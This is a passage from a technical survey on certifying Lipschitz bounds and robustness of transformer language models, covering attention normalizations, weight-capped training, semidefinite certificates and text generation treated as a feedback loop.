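LipsFormer also replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm and scales down the residual branches, but it does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz bound can keep growing. Newhouse and colleagues trained a LipsFormer on web text and calculated a bound of $10^{130}$ for the finished model.

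### Attention weights that sum to one in both directions

Pethick limits the signals before attention and replaces softmax with Sinkhorn normalization, which scales the rows and columns of a positive matrix until every row and every column sums to 1. A normalization layer with Lipschitz constant 1 first caps the length of each token. The query-key products are then divided by their largest possible value and multiplied by a chosen number $B$, which keeps every score between $-B$ and $B$. In the Frobenius norm, the resulting layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most

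$$(1 + 2B\,e^{4B})\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O\| .$$

The 1 comes from the values, because averaging with such weights cannot increase the total change. The other term comes from the scores. No weight exceeds $e^{4B}/(n - 1 + e^{4B})$, and this cancels the factor $n$ that would otherwise appear.

With unit weight norms, the bound at any context length is 1.3 for $B = 0.1$, 110 for $B = 1$ and about 12,000 for $B = 2$. A small constant again requires nearly even attention. At $B = 1$ and 1,000 tokens, no token's attention to another can exceed 5.2%. This design cannot be used with the causal mask of a text generator, for the reason given earlier.

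### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the fact that softmax is the gradient of a convex function. For a query token $x$ and context tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, their layer computes

$$x - \eta \sum_j p_j\,A y_j, \qquad p_j \propto e^{x^\top A y_j} .$$

If the same matrix $A$ produces both the scores and the values, the weighted average of the values is the gradient of $\log \sum_j e^{x^\top A y_j}$ with respect to $x$. A layer that subtracts this average from $x$, instead of adding it, therefore takes one step of gradient descent on this function.

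The second derivative of the function is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. If none of these vectors is longer than $\rho$, the matrix's eigenvalues lie between 0 and $\rho^2$. With a step size of at most $2/\rho^2$, the update therefore never increases the distance between two queries, by the same cocoercivity argument that allowed subtracting up to four times the softmax weights from the logits. The limit can be raised to $8/D^2$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two of the vectors $Ay_j$, because only their spread affects the covariance. The feed-forward layers have a similar form, $x - \tau W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and are 1-Lipschitz for $\tau \le 2/\|W\|^2$.

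The constant of 1 applies when the query changes and the context stays fixed. In self-attention, changing a token also changes its context, so this bound doesn't apply. For example, suppose there are two tokens, both numbers between $-1$ and $1$, with $A = 1$ and the largest permitted step, $\eta = 2$. If the second token is $-1$, moving the first from 0.9 to 1 changes its output by 0.205, about twice the change in the token. Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer is also Lipschitz in the context, but with a constant that depends on the domain and, for a whole network, on the depth. They cite an anonymous 2026 submission that builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from proximal maps.

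Their main theorem applies to any real-valued function on a closed and bounded set that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context, with changes in context measured in Wasserstein distance. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some network of this type stays within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere on the set and satisfies the same two Lipschitz bounds. The proof shows that the maximum and minimum of two such networks are also networks of this type, and that a network can match any two permitted values at two given inputs. The approximation then follows from a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem.

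The theorem shows that the Lipschitz limits do not prevent good approximation, but it does not bound the network's size. The networks' input and output maps have no separate norm limits, so multiplying the layers' bounds may not prove that the complete network satisfies the Lipschitz limits, although it does. Furuya and colleagues restrict the theorem to scalar outputs because vectors have no natural maximum.

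They also point out that the permitted step size depends on the set of signals that reaches each layer, which is hard to estimate precisely, though a crude estimate is possible. If all tokens have length at most $R$ and $\|A\| = 1$, the step $2/R^2$ is safe and lengthens a token by at most $2/R$. Starting from $R = 1$, the estimate of $R$ grows to about 10 by the 24th attention layer, even if the feed-forward layers add no length. The permitted step size falls from 2 to 0.02, so attention in the deeper layers can change the tokens very little.

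### Capping every weight matrix during training

Newhouse and colleagues trained complete language models with a certified bound. For each weight matrix, they limit the largest factor by which it can increase a vector's root mean square. Their architecture needs three changes:

- Attention divides the query-key products by the head dimension, as in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, and multiplies its output by $1/3$. For signals with a root mean square of at most 1, this lowers the bound on its gain from 3 to 1.
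- Each residual step computes a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of layers. If the block has constant 1, so does the whole step. The usual sum $x + \text{block}(x)$ can double the bound every time.
- The activation function is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289.

The optimizer can also limit the norms of the weight matrices. Muon's updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate $\ell$. With weight decay $\lambda$, a matrix of norm $w$ has norm at most $(1 - \lambda\ell)w + \ell$ after the next step, so the norm never exceeds $1/\lambda$ if it starts below that value. AdamW, the more common optimizer, has no such limit on its updates. Newhouse and colleagues also tested capping the norms directly. Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value when that value is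 too large, and a method they call spectral soft cap reduces the large singular values and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged.

In small networks, training with Muon and the soft cap lowered the Lipschitz bound without reducing accuracy. Two image classifiers without attention both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the bound was 7,619 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay and 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and the soft cap. The Muon-trained classifier also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

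A small transformer with three layers, a width of 256 and a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, which may not have been well tuned. Relaxing the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20.

On web text, the same approach became much more expensive. The models in the next table have about 145 million parameters:

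| Model | Cap on weight norms | Certified bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Second baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 37.4% | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
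| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 has a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the tuned baseline. The geometric mean of the probability it assigns to the correct next token is 1 in 156, compared with 1 in 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text. Training diverged when Newhouse and colleagues used their architecture without a weight cap.

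The bound rises so steeply because relaxing the cap allows both larger Lipschitz constants and larger activations. With a cap of 16, a feed-forward block can have a Lipschitz constant of up to $16 \times 16 = 256$ and can increase the norm of its input by the same factor. The bound for the next attention layer grows with the square of that norm. Once the blocks have constants above 1, the weighted residual connections no longer prevent growth with depth. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose the weight cap and the two scale factors for the attention and output logits, so they searched over many combinations.

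### What the bounds and the activations show

A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a robustness certificate, because dividing any realistic value of the top token's lead over the second by it gives a radius far below floating-point rounding error. The bound also doesn't show that the model is sensitive, because it multiplies the worst cases of each layer, which may not all occur for the same input.

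The largest activation of 160 suggests that these worst cases do not occur together on ordinary text. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case, and they hope that such small activations will allow low-precision training. But small activations do not imply a small Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the output changes with the input. For example, $\tanh(1000x)$ never exceeds 1, although its slope at zero is 1,000. The measurement therefore gives no upper bound on the gain, even for the measured texts.

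Comparing against 148,480 also overstates the effect of capping the weights. The second baseline has no cap, and its largest activation was 1,464. LipsFormer, also uncapped, had the second-lowest value in the table, so the architecture accounts for much of the difference.

Even the bound of 10 certifies less than it seems to. It measures the output logits by their root mean square over the vocabulary. For 50,000 possible tokens, a root mean square of 1 corresponds to a vector of length 224, and the change could fall entirely on the top two logits. If every input embedding moves by a root mean square of $\varepsilon$, the lead of the top token can shrink by up to

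$$\sqrt2 \cdot 224 \cdot 10\,\varepsilon \approx 3{,}200\,\varepsilon .$$

A lead of 5 is therefore safe only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0016. The embeddings in this model have a root mean square of at most 1, and two unrelated embeddings of that size are about 1.4 apart, so the certificate covers tiny shifts in the embeddings but not replacing one word with another. Bounding the difference between two logits directly might certify a much larger $\varepsilon$, because few inputs are likely to concentrate the whole change on those two logits.

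### Comparison with convolutional networks

In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues say they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The closest candidate for a counterexample is *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023), which makes all linear maps in attention orthogonal, bounds the softmax part separately and certifies the resulting models on several language tasks. It reports better results than earlier certificates for transformers, but this does not show that its radii are comparable to those of convolutional networks, because radii for word embeddings do not translate into radii for images.

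Work on certified image models has instead moved away from attention. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, found that large inputs and high-dimensional attention modules make Lipschitz transformers hard to train. They built on ShiftViT, a vision transformer that exchanges information by shifting parts of the image features to neighboring positions. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified models to more than a billion parameters and also avoids attention, on the grounds that it lacks straightforward Lipschitz control. As Brau and colleagues describe it, LipNeXt mixes positions by

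$$x \mapsto R^\top S(Rx) ,$$

where $R$ is a learned orthogonal matrix and $S$ shifts features between positions. Both preserve lengths, so the step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 without any loss in the bound. The price is that the pattern of exchange is fixed, whereas attention chooses its sources by their content.

Pethick's paper appeared in November 2026, after the tutorial, but does not change this picture. It reports certified radii for a single SwiGLU block on an artificial ten-class problem, where limiting both row norms and spectral norms gave a median radius 1.2 times as large as limiting spectral norms alone, at 70% accuracy. The paper's language-model experiments measure training speed, not how large a perturbation the trained model can withstand.

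## A semidefinite certificate for a transformer block

One matrix inequality can combine the constraints for softmax, normalization and products, just as LipSDP combines the constraints for the units of an ordinary network. The resulting certificate is global for attention over fixed keys and values, but holds only on a region when the keys and values depend on the input. Each further layer then needs its own region.

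### Attention over a stored memory

A translation model that writes its output word by word attends to the source text's keys and values, which stay fixed as it writes. A text generator likewise stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, but the newest token adds a key and a value that do change.

Let $x$ be the query. The rows of $K$ are the keys $k_j$, already divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and the columns of $V$ are the values $v_j$. The logits are then $s = Kx$ and the output is $Vp$. This is a linear map, a nonlinearity and another linear map, the same form as the network in the single-layer theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues. To prove $\|V\Delta p\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$, we add the basic softmax constraint with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ and require

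$$\|V\Delta p\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\lambda\big(\Delta p^\top K\Delta x - 2\|\Delta p\|^2\big) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta p$. As a matrix inequality, this is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & \lambda K^\top \\ \lambda K & V^\top V - 4\lambda I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Suppose $K$ and $V$ have spectral norm 1. In the worst case, both reach this norm on the same combination of tokens, and the inequality reduces to $\rho\,(4\lambda - 1) \ge \lambda^2$. The smallest possible $\rho$ is $1/4$, at $\lambda = 1/2$, so the Lipschitz bound is $1/2$. Multiplying the norms of the three parts gives the same bound.

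A single multiplier can beat the product of norms, but by no more than a factor of two. Eliminating $\Delta x$ turns the matrix inequality into

$$V^\top V + \frac{\lambda^2}{\rho}\,KK^\top \preceq 4\lambda I .$$

Each term on the left must satisfy this on its own, so $4\lambda \ge \|V\|^2$ and $\rho \ge \lambda\|K\|^2/4$. Together these give $\sqrt\rho \ge \|K\|\,\|V\|/4$, which is half the product bound. The diagonal matrices with entries $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ come very close to this limit. For them, the product bound is 50 and the certificate gives 25.0, which is the exact constant.

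The matrix constraints $\Delta p^\top\Delta s \ge \Delta p^\top N\Delta p$ can improve the bound much more. With $N$ in place of $2I$, the condition becomes $V^\top V + (\lambda^2/\rho)KK^\top \preceq 2\lambda N$, and the best choice is the $N$ that makes the two sides equal. This $N$ is valid if $N_{ii} + N_{jj} - 2N_{ij} \le 4$ for every pair of tokens. Writing $t = \lambda/\sqrt\rho$ and solving for the bound gives

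$$L = \min_{t > 0}\,\max_{i,j}\ \frac18\left(\frac{\|v_i - v_j\|^2}{t} + t\,\|k_i - k_j\|^2\right) .$$

This needs no semidefinite solver, only the distances between pairs of tokens and a search over one number. If $D_K$ and $D_V$ are the largest distances between two keys and between two values, the bound is at most $D_KD_V/4$. It is never worse than the bound from the single multiplier, which corresponds to $N = 2I$. The table compares the bounds on three small memories:

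| Keys and values | Product of norms | Single multiplier | Distance formula | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, diagonal matrices above | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4,096 tokens, half with key and value $1$, half with $-1$ | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 |
| Keys $1, -1, 0, 0$ and values $0, 0, 1, -1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the second memory, the layer computes $\tanh x$ for any number of tokens. In the third, the last two tokens always have equal logits, so their values cancel and the output is always zero. The certificate does not capture this because its softmax constraints must hold for all logits, including logits these keys cannot produce.

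With QK normalization and gains of 1, the scaled keys have length less than 1. The formula then bounds the gain from the normalized query to the output by the length of the longest value, regardless of the context length. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that correlations between logits and the coupling between logits and values could both improve on separate intervals for the logits. The fixed-memory certificate uses both because $K$ and $V$ appear in the same inequality.

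The single-multiplier bound is also 25 times smaller on any region where one token keeps at least 99% of the weight throughout, because the cocoercivity constant there rises from 2 to 50 by a lemma in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*.

### Keys and values that depend on the input

In self-attention, a change in the tokens changes the keys and values too. With bars for the midpoints between the old and new signals, and the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ again included in the keys, the changes for one query $q$ are

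$$\Delta s_j = \bar k_j^\top\Delta q + \bar q^\top\Delta k_j, \qquad \Delta o = \sum_j \big(\bar v_j\,\Delta p_j + \bar p_j\,\Delta v_j\big) .$$

The midpoints are unknown, so the certificate must use the bounded-region constraints described earlier, which require a box containing the queries, keys and values. We can then add a row to the matrix for every product and use the solver to find the weights.

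The result can be much looser than the fixed-memory certificate, even when only the query moves. Take the memory of 4,096 tokens again, but suppose that the certificate knows each key and value only to within $h$ of $1$ or $-1$. Using the softmax constraints for the known part and a separate error limit for each product, the inequality certifies a gain of

$$\big(1 + h\sqrt{n/2}\,\big)^2 .$$

This is 2.1 for $h = 0.01$ and 31 for $h = 0.1$. The distance formula shows that the true gain is at most $(1+h)^2$, which is 1.02 and 1.21 for these two values. The gap arises because the separate limits allow all 4,096 errors to take their worst signs at once, which a single query and softmax cannot produce. The tighter result in the fixed-memory case came from an $N$ that depends on the exact keys and values, which are no longer available.

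Control engineers have accepted a similar loss for simpler systems with products. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental quadratic constraints to design controllers for systems that contain neural networks, and notes that this makes the resulting matrix inequalities conservative. Its networks use scalar activations, so it does not have to handle softmax, where each output depends on every input.

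### Proving that the signals stay in the box

A separate calculation has to establish the box before the solver can use it, because the incremental inequality concerns only differences between signals and so cannot prove a bound on the signals themselves.

For ordinary networks, Hashemi and colleagues pass a box through the layers, as described earlier. Each activation layer then needs to satisfy its constraint only on the signals that can reach it, and one matrix inequality combines all the layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives every unit its own slope limits and splits the large inequality into smaller ones, which makes the method practical for deeper networks.

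For transformers, each set depends on the one before it, and Furuya and colleagues define the sets for their attention layers recursively. Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, use the same construction to prove that a transformer with a fixed context length has a finite gain on any closed and bounded set of inputs. They take the image of each block as the domain of the next and multiply the blocks' Lipschitz constants. The product is finite but may be large.

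The chain can fail abruptly because a larger region permits a larger gain, which makes the next region larger still. Suppose each layer turns a region of radius $\varepsilon$ into one of radius $\varepsilon\,(1.1 + \varepsilon^2)$, which is the form of LoFAST's bound for short tokens and certain weight norms. A starting radius of 0.01 grows to about 0.10 after 24 layers, nearly what the factor 1.1 alone would give. A starting radius of 0.1 passes 1 after 14 layers and 70 after 16, and then grows faster than exponentially.

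Normalization before attention prevents this runaway growth in attention's inputs because it keeps every token's norm below $\sqrt d$. But the resulting global box is too large to give much information about the keys and values at a given input. The chain therefore determines whether the certificate can use tight local constraints or must use loose global ones.

Wider regions also loosen linear bounds on softmax. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that the error from replacing softmax with a chord grows with the width of the logit intervals and dominates for large perturbations. To determine only which token receives the most attention, the paper bounds the differences between logits instead of bounding softmax. This works because softmax preserves the order of the logits, and terms that depend only on the shared query cancel in the differences.

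### Residual connections

A stack of 12 transformer blocks has 24 residual additions. If each added correction has Lipschitz constant 1, the rule for residual steps gives a Lipschitz bound of $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, for the whole stack. To keep this bound below 3, each correction would need a constant of at most about 0.047.

Whether the doubling happens depends on the sign of the correction. Let a memory hold two tokens with keys $1$ and $-1$ and values $1$ and $-1$, so that attention computes $\tanh x$. The residual step $x + \tanh x$ maps zero to itself and has slope 2 there, so 24 steps have slope $2^{24}$ at zero. If we swap the two values, the step becomes $x - \tanh x$, whose slope lies between 0 and 1, so 24 steps have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The rule of adding constants gives the same bound in both cases, $2^{24}$ or about 16.8 million.

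A matrix inequality can tell the two cases apart. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat a network as a dynamical system in which the layer number plays the role of time. After layer $k$, they measure differences with a matrix $X_k$ that the solver chooses. Each layer with input change $\Delta u$ and output change $\Delta y$ must satisfy

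$$\Delta u^\top X_{k-1}\,\Delta u \ge \Delta y^\top X_k\,\Delta y .$$

With $X_0 = \rho I$ at the input and $X_l = I$ at the output, chaining these inequalities proves the Lipschitz bound $\sqrt\rho$. They also give a matrix inequality for a residual layer with scalar activations. The same derivation for a residual step $x + V\,\text{softmax}(Kx)$ over a fixed memory gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{k-1} - X_k & -\lambda K^\top - X_kV \\ -\lambda K - V^\top X_k & 4\lambda I - V^\top X_kV \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

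where $\succeq 0$ means that no eigenvalue is negative. For the step $x - \tanh x$, choosing $\lambda = 1$ and $X_{k-1} = X_k = 1$ makes the off-diagonal entries vanish and leaves only nonnegative eigenvalues. The certificate therefore gives the correct constant of 1 for any number of steps.

A cheaper formula gives the same answer here. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) splits each activation into a linear part with the average slope and a remainder, then combines the linear part with the residual connection. Softmax allows the same split, because subtracting a quarter of the logits from its output leaves a map with Lipschitz constant $1/4$. The residual step then has a constant of at most

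$$\big\|I + \tfrac14 VK\big\| + \tfrac14\|V\|\,\|K\| .$$

For the two-token memory this is 2 or 1, depending on the sign of the values.

Unlike this formula, the matrices $X_k$ can also track directions across layers. Suppose each of 24 steps doubles a different coordinate of the residual stream. The true constant is 2, but multiplying the constants of the steps gives $2^{24}$. The chain of matrices gives the true constant because $X_k$ can weight each coordinate separately. If all 24 steps double the same coordinate, the true constant is $2^{24}$, and no certificate can give a smaller bound.

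### How much a joint inequality recovers

Pauli and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, splitting the large LipSDP inequality into one inequality per layer does not loosen the Lipschitz bound. The bound becomes looser when each part is reduced to a single number and these numbers are multiplied. They measured how much looser it becomes on two residual networks that classify handwritten digits, a fully connected one of width 64 and a convolutional one with 16 channels, each with eight residual blocks.

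| Network | Empirical lower bound | Joint inequality | Parts certified separately | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13.3 | 13.6 | 24–25 | 26.0 |
| Convolutional | 15.3 | 101 | 176 | 343 |

For the fully connected network, the joint bound is within 3% of the lower bound. For the convolutional network, the gap is still more than a factor of six, perhaps partly because the method requires $X_k$ to apply the same matrix at every position in the image. The computations took 229 and 89 seconds on a laptop, which ran out of memory on two larger convolutional networks.

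These results suggest that a joint inequality would improve a transformer's bound, but probably not enough. The joint bound was 1.9 times tighter than the product of norms for the first network and 3.4 times tighter for the second. If the improvement per block stayed the same, the bound for 48 residual steps would be about 50 to 1,500 times tighter. The certified transformer of Newhouse and colleagues that came within three percentage points of their baseline's accuracy has a bound of $10^{110}$. The extrapolation is crude, since both digit classifiers had small weights and so left the joint inequality little room to improve the bound, but dividing $10^{110}$ by 1,500 still leaves more than $10^{106}$.

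Size is another obstacle, since a full matrix $X_k$ for 1,000 tokens of width 1,024 would take about 8 terabytes. Using the same 1,024 × 1,024 matrix for every token would reduce this to 8 megabytes, but would risk the looseness seen in the convolutional network. Depth is easier to handle. *ECLipsE* processes one layer at a time, and its memory use does not grow with the number of layers, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026).

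One can also write a whole residual network as a single inequality, as Pauli and colleagues do in their paper on sorting activations. In this inequality, every later layer interacts with every earlier one because the residual connections carry each correction forward. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) uses such inequalities to design networks rather than analyze them. It factors the matrix in the inequality to derive conditions on the weights that ensure a chosen Lipschitz bound. This avoids a computationally demanding check after training but limits which weights the network can learn.

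Normalization can cancel the improvement from the joint inequality. If RMSNorm is placed before attention in the example $x - \tanh x$, with a token of width 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the slope of the step at zero changes from 0 to $1 - 1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or about $-315$. Zero still maps to zero, so 24 steps have a gain of about $10^{60}$ there. This is the actual gain, not an artifact of a loose bound, so the chain of regions also has to exclude tokens near zero.

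### Published attempts

About a dozen arXiv searches found no semidefinite or IQC certificate for a network with softmax attention, though so small a search could have missed one. The method of Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer covers fully connected, convolutional, state-space, pooling and residual layers, but not attention. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification in general as still at a very early stage.

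The closest work on transformer controllers is *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026), in which Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the optimal controllers of linear systems such as pendulums, motors and robot arms. The transformer takes a window of recent states and the weights of the cost function as input, and outputs a control action.

The deterministic guarantee from Bin Mohaya and colleagues limits the control error without using the structure of attention. It assumes a region in which the transformer's output and the optimal action are both bounded, and adds the two bounds. If the error is small enough compared with the region, a Lyapunov function (a measure of distance from rest) shows that the state never leaves a certain ellipsoid. The error limit is likely to be very loose because it does not depend on how well the transformer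 imitates the optimal controller. They do not evaluate its constants for any of their 28 systems.

Their main certificate is statistical. For each system, they took the largest excess cost in 200 simulated runs as a threshold, then counted how often 1,000 new runs of 500 steps exceeded it. The physical parameters varied by up to 10%. With 95% confidence, the probability of exceeding the threshold is below 3.1% for every system. For 20 of the 28 systems, the threshold is less than 10% above the optimal cost. For the inverted pendulum it is 11 times the optimal cost, and the worst of the 1,000 runs had an excess of 62 times that cost. These guarantees hold for randomly drawn starting points and parameters and, unlike a semidefinite certificate, allow rare failures.

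Controllers without attention already have semidefinite certificates. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proves global exponential stability with a matrix inequality that has a separate weight for each activation. *Contractivity Analysis and Control Design for Lur'e Systems* (2025) analyzes linear systems in feedback with nonlinear maps, including cocoercive ones. Softmax is cocoercive, so a controller that attends to a fixed memory would fit this framework. A controller that computes its keys and values from recent states would also need product constraints and a proof that the states stay in the region where those constraints hold.

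## Text generation as a feedback loop

A text generator runs in a loop because each token it outputs becomes part of its next input. A certificate for one pass through the network therefore covers only one token. Certifying a longer text requires knowing how an early difference affects everything after it.

### The loop and its parts

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the token at step $t$, and suppose that the model reads the last $n$ tokens. The state is the window $\xi_t = (e_{t-n+1}, \dots, e_t)$, which evolves as

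$$\xi_{t+1} = A\,\xi_t + B\,e_{t+1}, \qquad e_{t+1} = \varphi(\xi_t, g_t) .$$

The matrix $A$ shifts every embedding by one position and drops the oldest, and $B$ writes the new embedding into the free position. The function $\varphi$ contains the transformer, which computes one logit per vocabulary token, and the sampler, which picks a token. The new embedding feeds back into the linear system, forming the standard feedback loop between a linear system and a nonlinearity.

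The signal $g_t$ is the randomness of the sampler. Gao and Pavel recall that drawing a token from softmax is equivalent to adding independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logits and picking the token with the largest sum. The sampler is then a fixed function, and the random numbers are an external disturbance. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, omits the random numbers. Messages from users, results from tools and rounding errors also disturb the loop.

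### Testing the premises of the stability theorem

The IQC theorem of Megretski and Rantzer assumes that the loop has well-defined solutions. A text generator always does, because each token depends only on earlier ones. The theorem also assumes signals of finite energy, meaning that their squared lengths add up to a finite number. The signals in text generation do not decay to zero, so one has to compare two runs and ask whether their difference has finite energy. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (Chaffey, Kharitenko et al., 2024) proves a version of the theorem for such differences. It requires both parts of the loop to have finite incremental gain.

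The linear part of the loop has a finite gain of $\sqrt n$, because each embedding stays in the window for $n$ steps. The sampler has no finite gain, because a tiny change in the logits can change the token. If the top two logits are 5.001 and 5.000, lowering the first by 0.001 and raising the second by 0.001 is enough. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, two embeddings can be 1.21 apart, so the output can change about 860 times as much as the logits. This ratio grows without limit as the top two logits get closer.

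Incremental stability is also a strong premise, because it would mean that two runs with different prompts and the same later disturbances eventually produce the same text, word for word. The vocabulary is finite, so two different embeddings are at least some fixed distance apart, and the difference between two texts has finite energy only if they differ in finitely many places. Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh (2006), in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, prove the corresponding fact for systems with finitely many input and output values.

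They also show that discrete outputs can stay different even when the states converge. Their example is the stable system $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + 1$, whose output is 0 for $x$ between $-2$ and 2, and 4 for $x$ from 2 up to 6. Starting from 0, the state approaches 2 from below, so the output is always 0. Starting from 4, the state approaches 2 from above, so the output is always 4.

Most language models pose a further problem because they attend to the whole text so far, so the state grows with every token and the stored keys and values never decay. If every later token gives the first one 10% of its attention, changing the first token's value shifts the attention output by the same amount at every step, so the difference has infinite energy. Sliding-window attention keeps the state finite, but information still travels from layer to layer through the cache. With 24 layers that each read 1,024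 tokens, one token can directly affect the next 24,552 positions.

Any text generator trivially has bounded output, a common goal in control, because every token comes from a finite set. This is true even of a generator that repeats one word forever or writes gibberish.

Experiments confirm that small differences become large at the sampler. *Chaos in reason* ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding and slightly perturbed the prompt embeddings. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and their hidden states sometimes moved closer together. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly. With attention limited to a window of intermediate size, many runs never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window before the perturbation could change a token.

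### Certifying one continuation

The discreteness that breaks the theorem also gives a simple certificate for a given text. As long as two greedy runs have produced the same tokens, the feedback path carries no difference at all, and only the prompts differ. Suppose that the top logit leads by $m_t$ at step $t$, and that the logits at that step have Lipschitz constant $L_t$ with respect to the prompt embeddings, with the later tokens fixed. By induction, no prompt perturbation shorter than

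$$\min_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt2\,L_t}$$

changes any token of the text. Errors do not build up from step to step, but the closest decision limits the whole certificate. If the leads were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the smallest of 1,000 would be about 0.01.

For random sampling, the softmax inequality $\|\Delta p\|_1 \le \|\Delta s\|_\infty$ plays the same role. If the perturbation changes each logit by at most $\eta$, one can pair the random draws of the two runs so that the runs pick different tokens with probability at most $\eta/(2T)$ at each step. Over 1,000 tokens with $T = 1$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the texts differ with probability at most 5%. Neither argument limits how far the texts diverge after the first different token.

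### Feeding back a continuous state

Replacing the sampled token with a continuous signal removes the discontinuity. Soft Thinking, a reasoning method, feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, analyzes a simplified version with a fixed prompt followed by one such "soft token" $x$. The next soft token is $F(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,e_i$. When the model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, the derivative is

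$$DF(x) = \frac1T\,\operatorname{Cov}_p(e)\,H(x) ,$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}_p(e)$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the next-token probabilities and $H$ is the Jacobian of the network up to its last hidden state.

This loop has a finite gain, so a contraction proof is possible. The covariance has norm at most $D^2/4$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two embeddings. If $\|H\|$ never exceeds $L$, the loop contracts to a single fixed point whenever $T > D^2L/4$. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measured values of $\|H\|$ put this threshold above 2,700 at every setting sampled. At that temperature, two tokens whose logits differ by 50 have probabilities within 2% of each other, so the output hardly depends on the input. In four long sweeps, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

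Much of the gap comes from multiplying worst cases, as it does for layers. Multiplying the norms of even the exact Jacobians along an orbit gave a typical estimated growth factor of 13 per step in loops that actually settled into repeating text. Taking the norm of the product of 16 successive Jacobians correctly identified growth or decay in 22 of 24 cases.

But even a tighter method could not prove global contraction at all useful temperatures, because some of these loops do not contract. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 dense models that Jones swept on regular grids. Jones also used interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed error bounds, to prove that the Qwen model has an attracting cycle of eight soft tokens. At another setting, attracting cycles of two and three soft tokens coexist, so the starting point determines the long-run text. These proofs cover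 a full transformer in a feedback loop, but only near particular orbits and with a context that does not grow.

Jones tested how rounding errors affect the two regimes by running loops twice in high precision, changing only how the GPU grouped the requests. The text differed between runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. In the 16-bit format common in deployment, the two runs diverged within a few steps for both kinds of loop.

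For simpler softmax loops, the exact stability limit is known. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, considers feedback in which the logits depend linearly on the previous probabilities, as in $p_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\beta(Wp_t + b))$. With $\Pi$ for the matrix that subtracts the mean, the softmax constraint gives

$$\|\Delta p_{t+1}\| \le \tfrac12\,\beta\,\|\Pi W\Pi\|\,\|\Delta p_t\| ,$$

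so the loop has a unique, globally stable fixed point if $\beta\|\Pi W\Pi\| < 2$. Wang proves that 2 is the sharp threshold. The older softmax constant of 1 would halve it.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, finds the same number for a mixture of two tokens. Let $u$ be 1 for the pure first token, $-1$ for the pure second and 0 for an equal mixture. If the network carries the mixture through to its logits linearly, then

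$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{b + Lu_t}{2}\Big) ,$$

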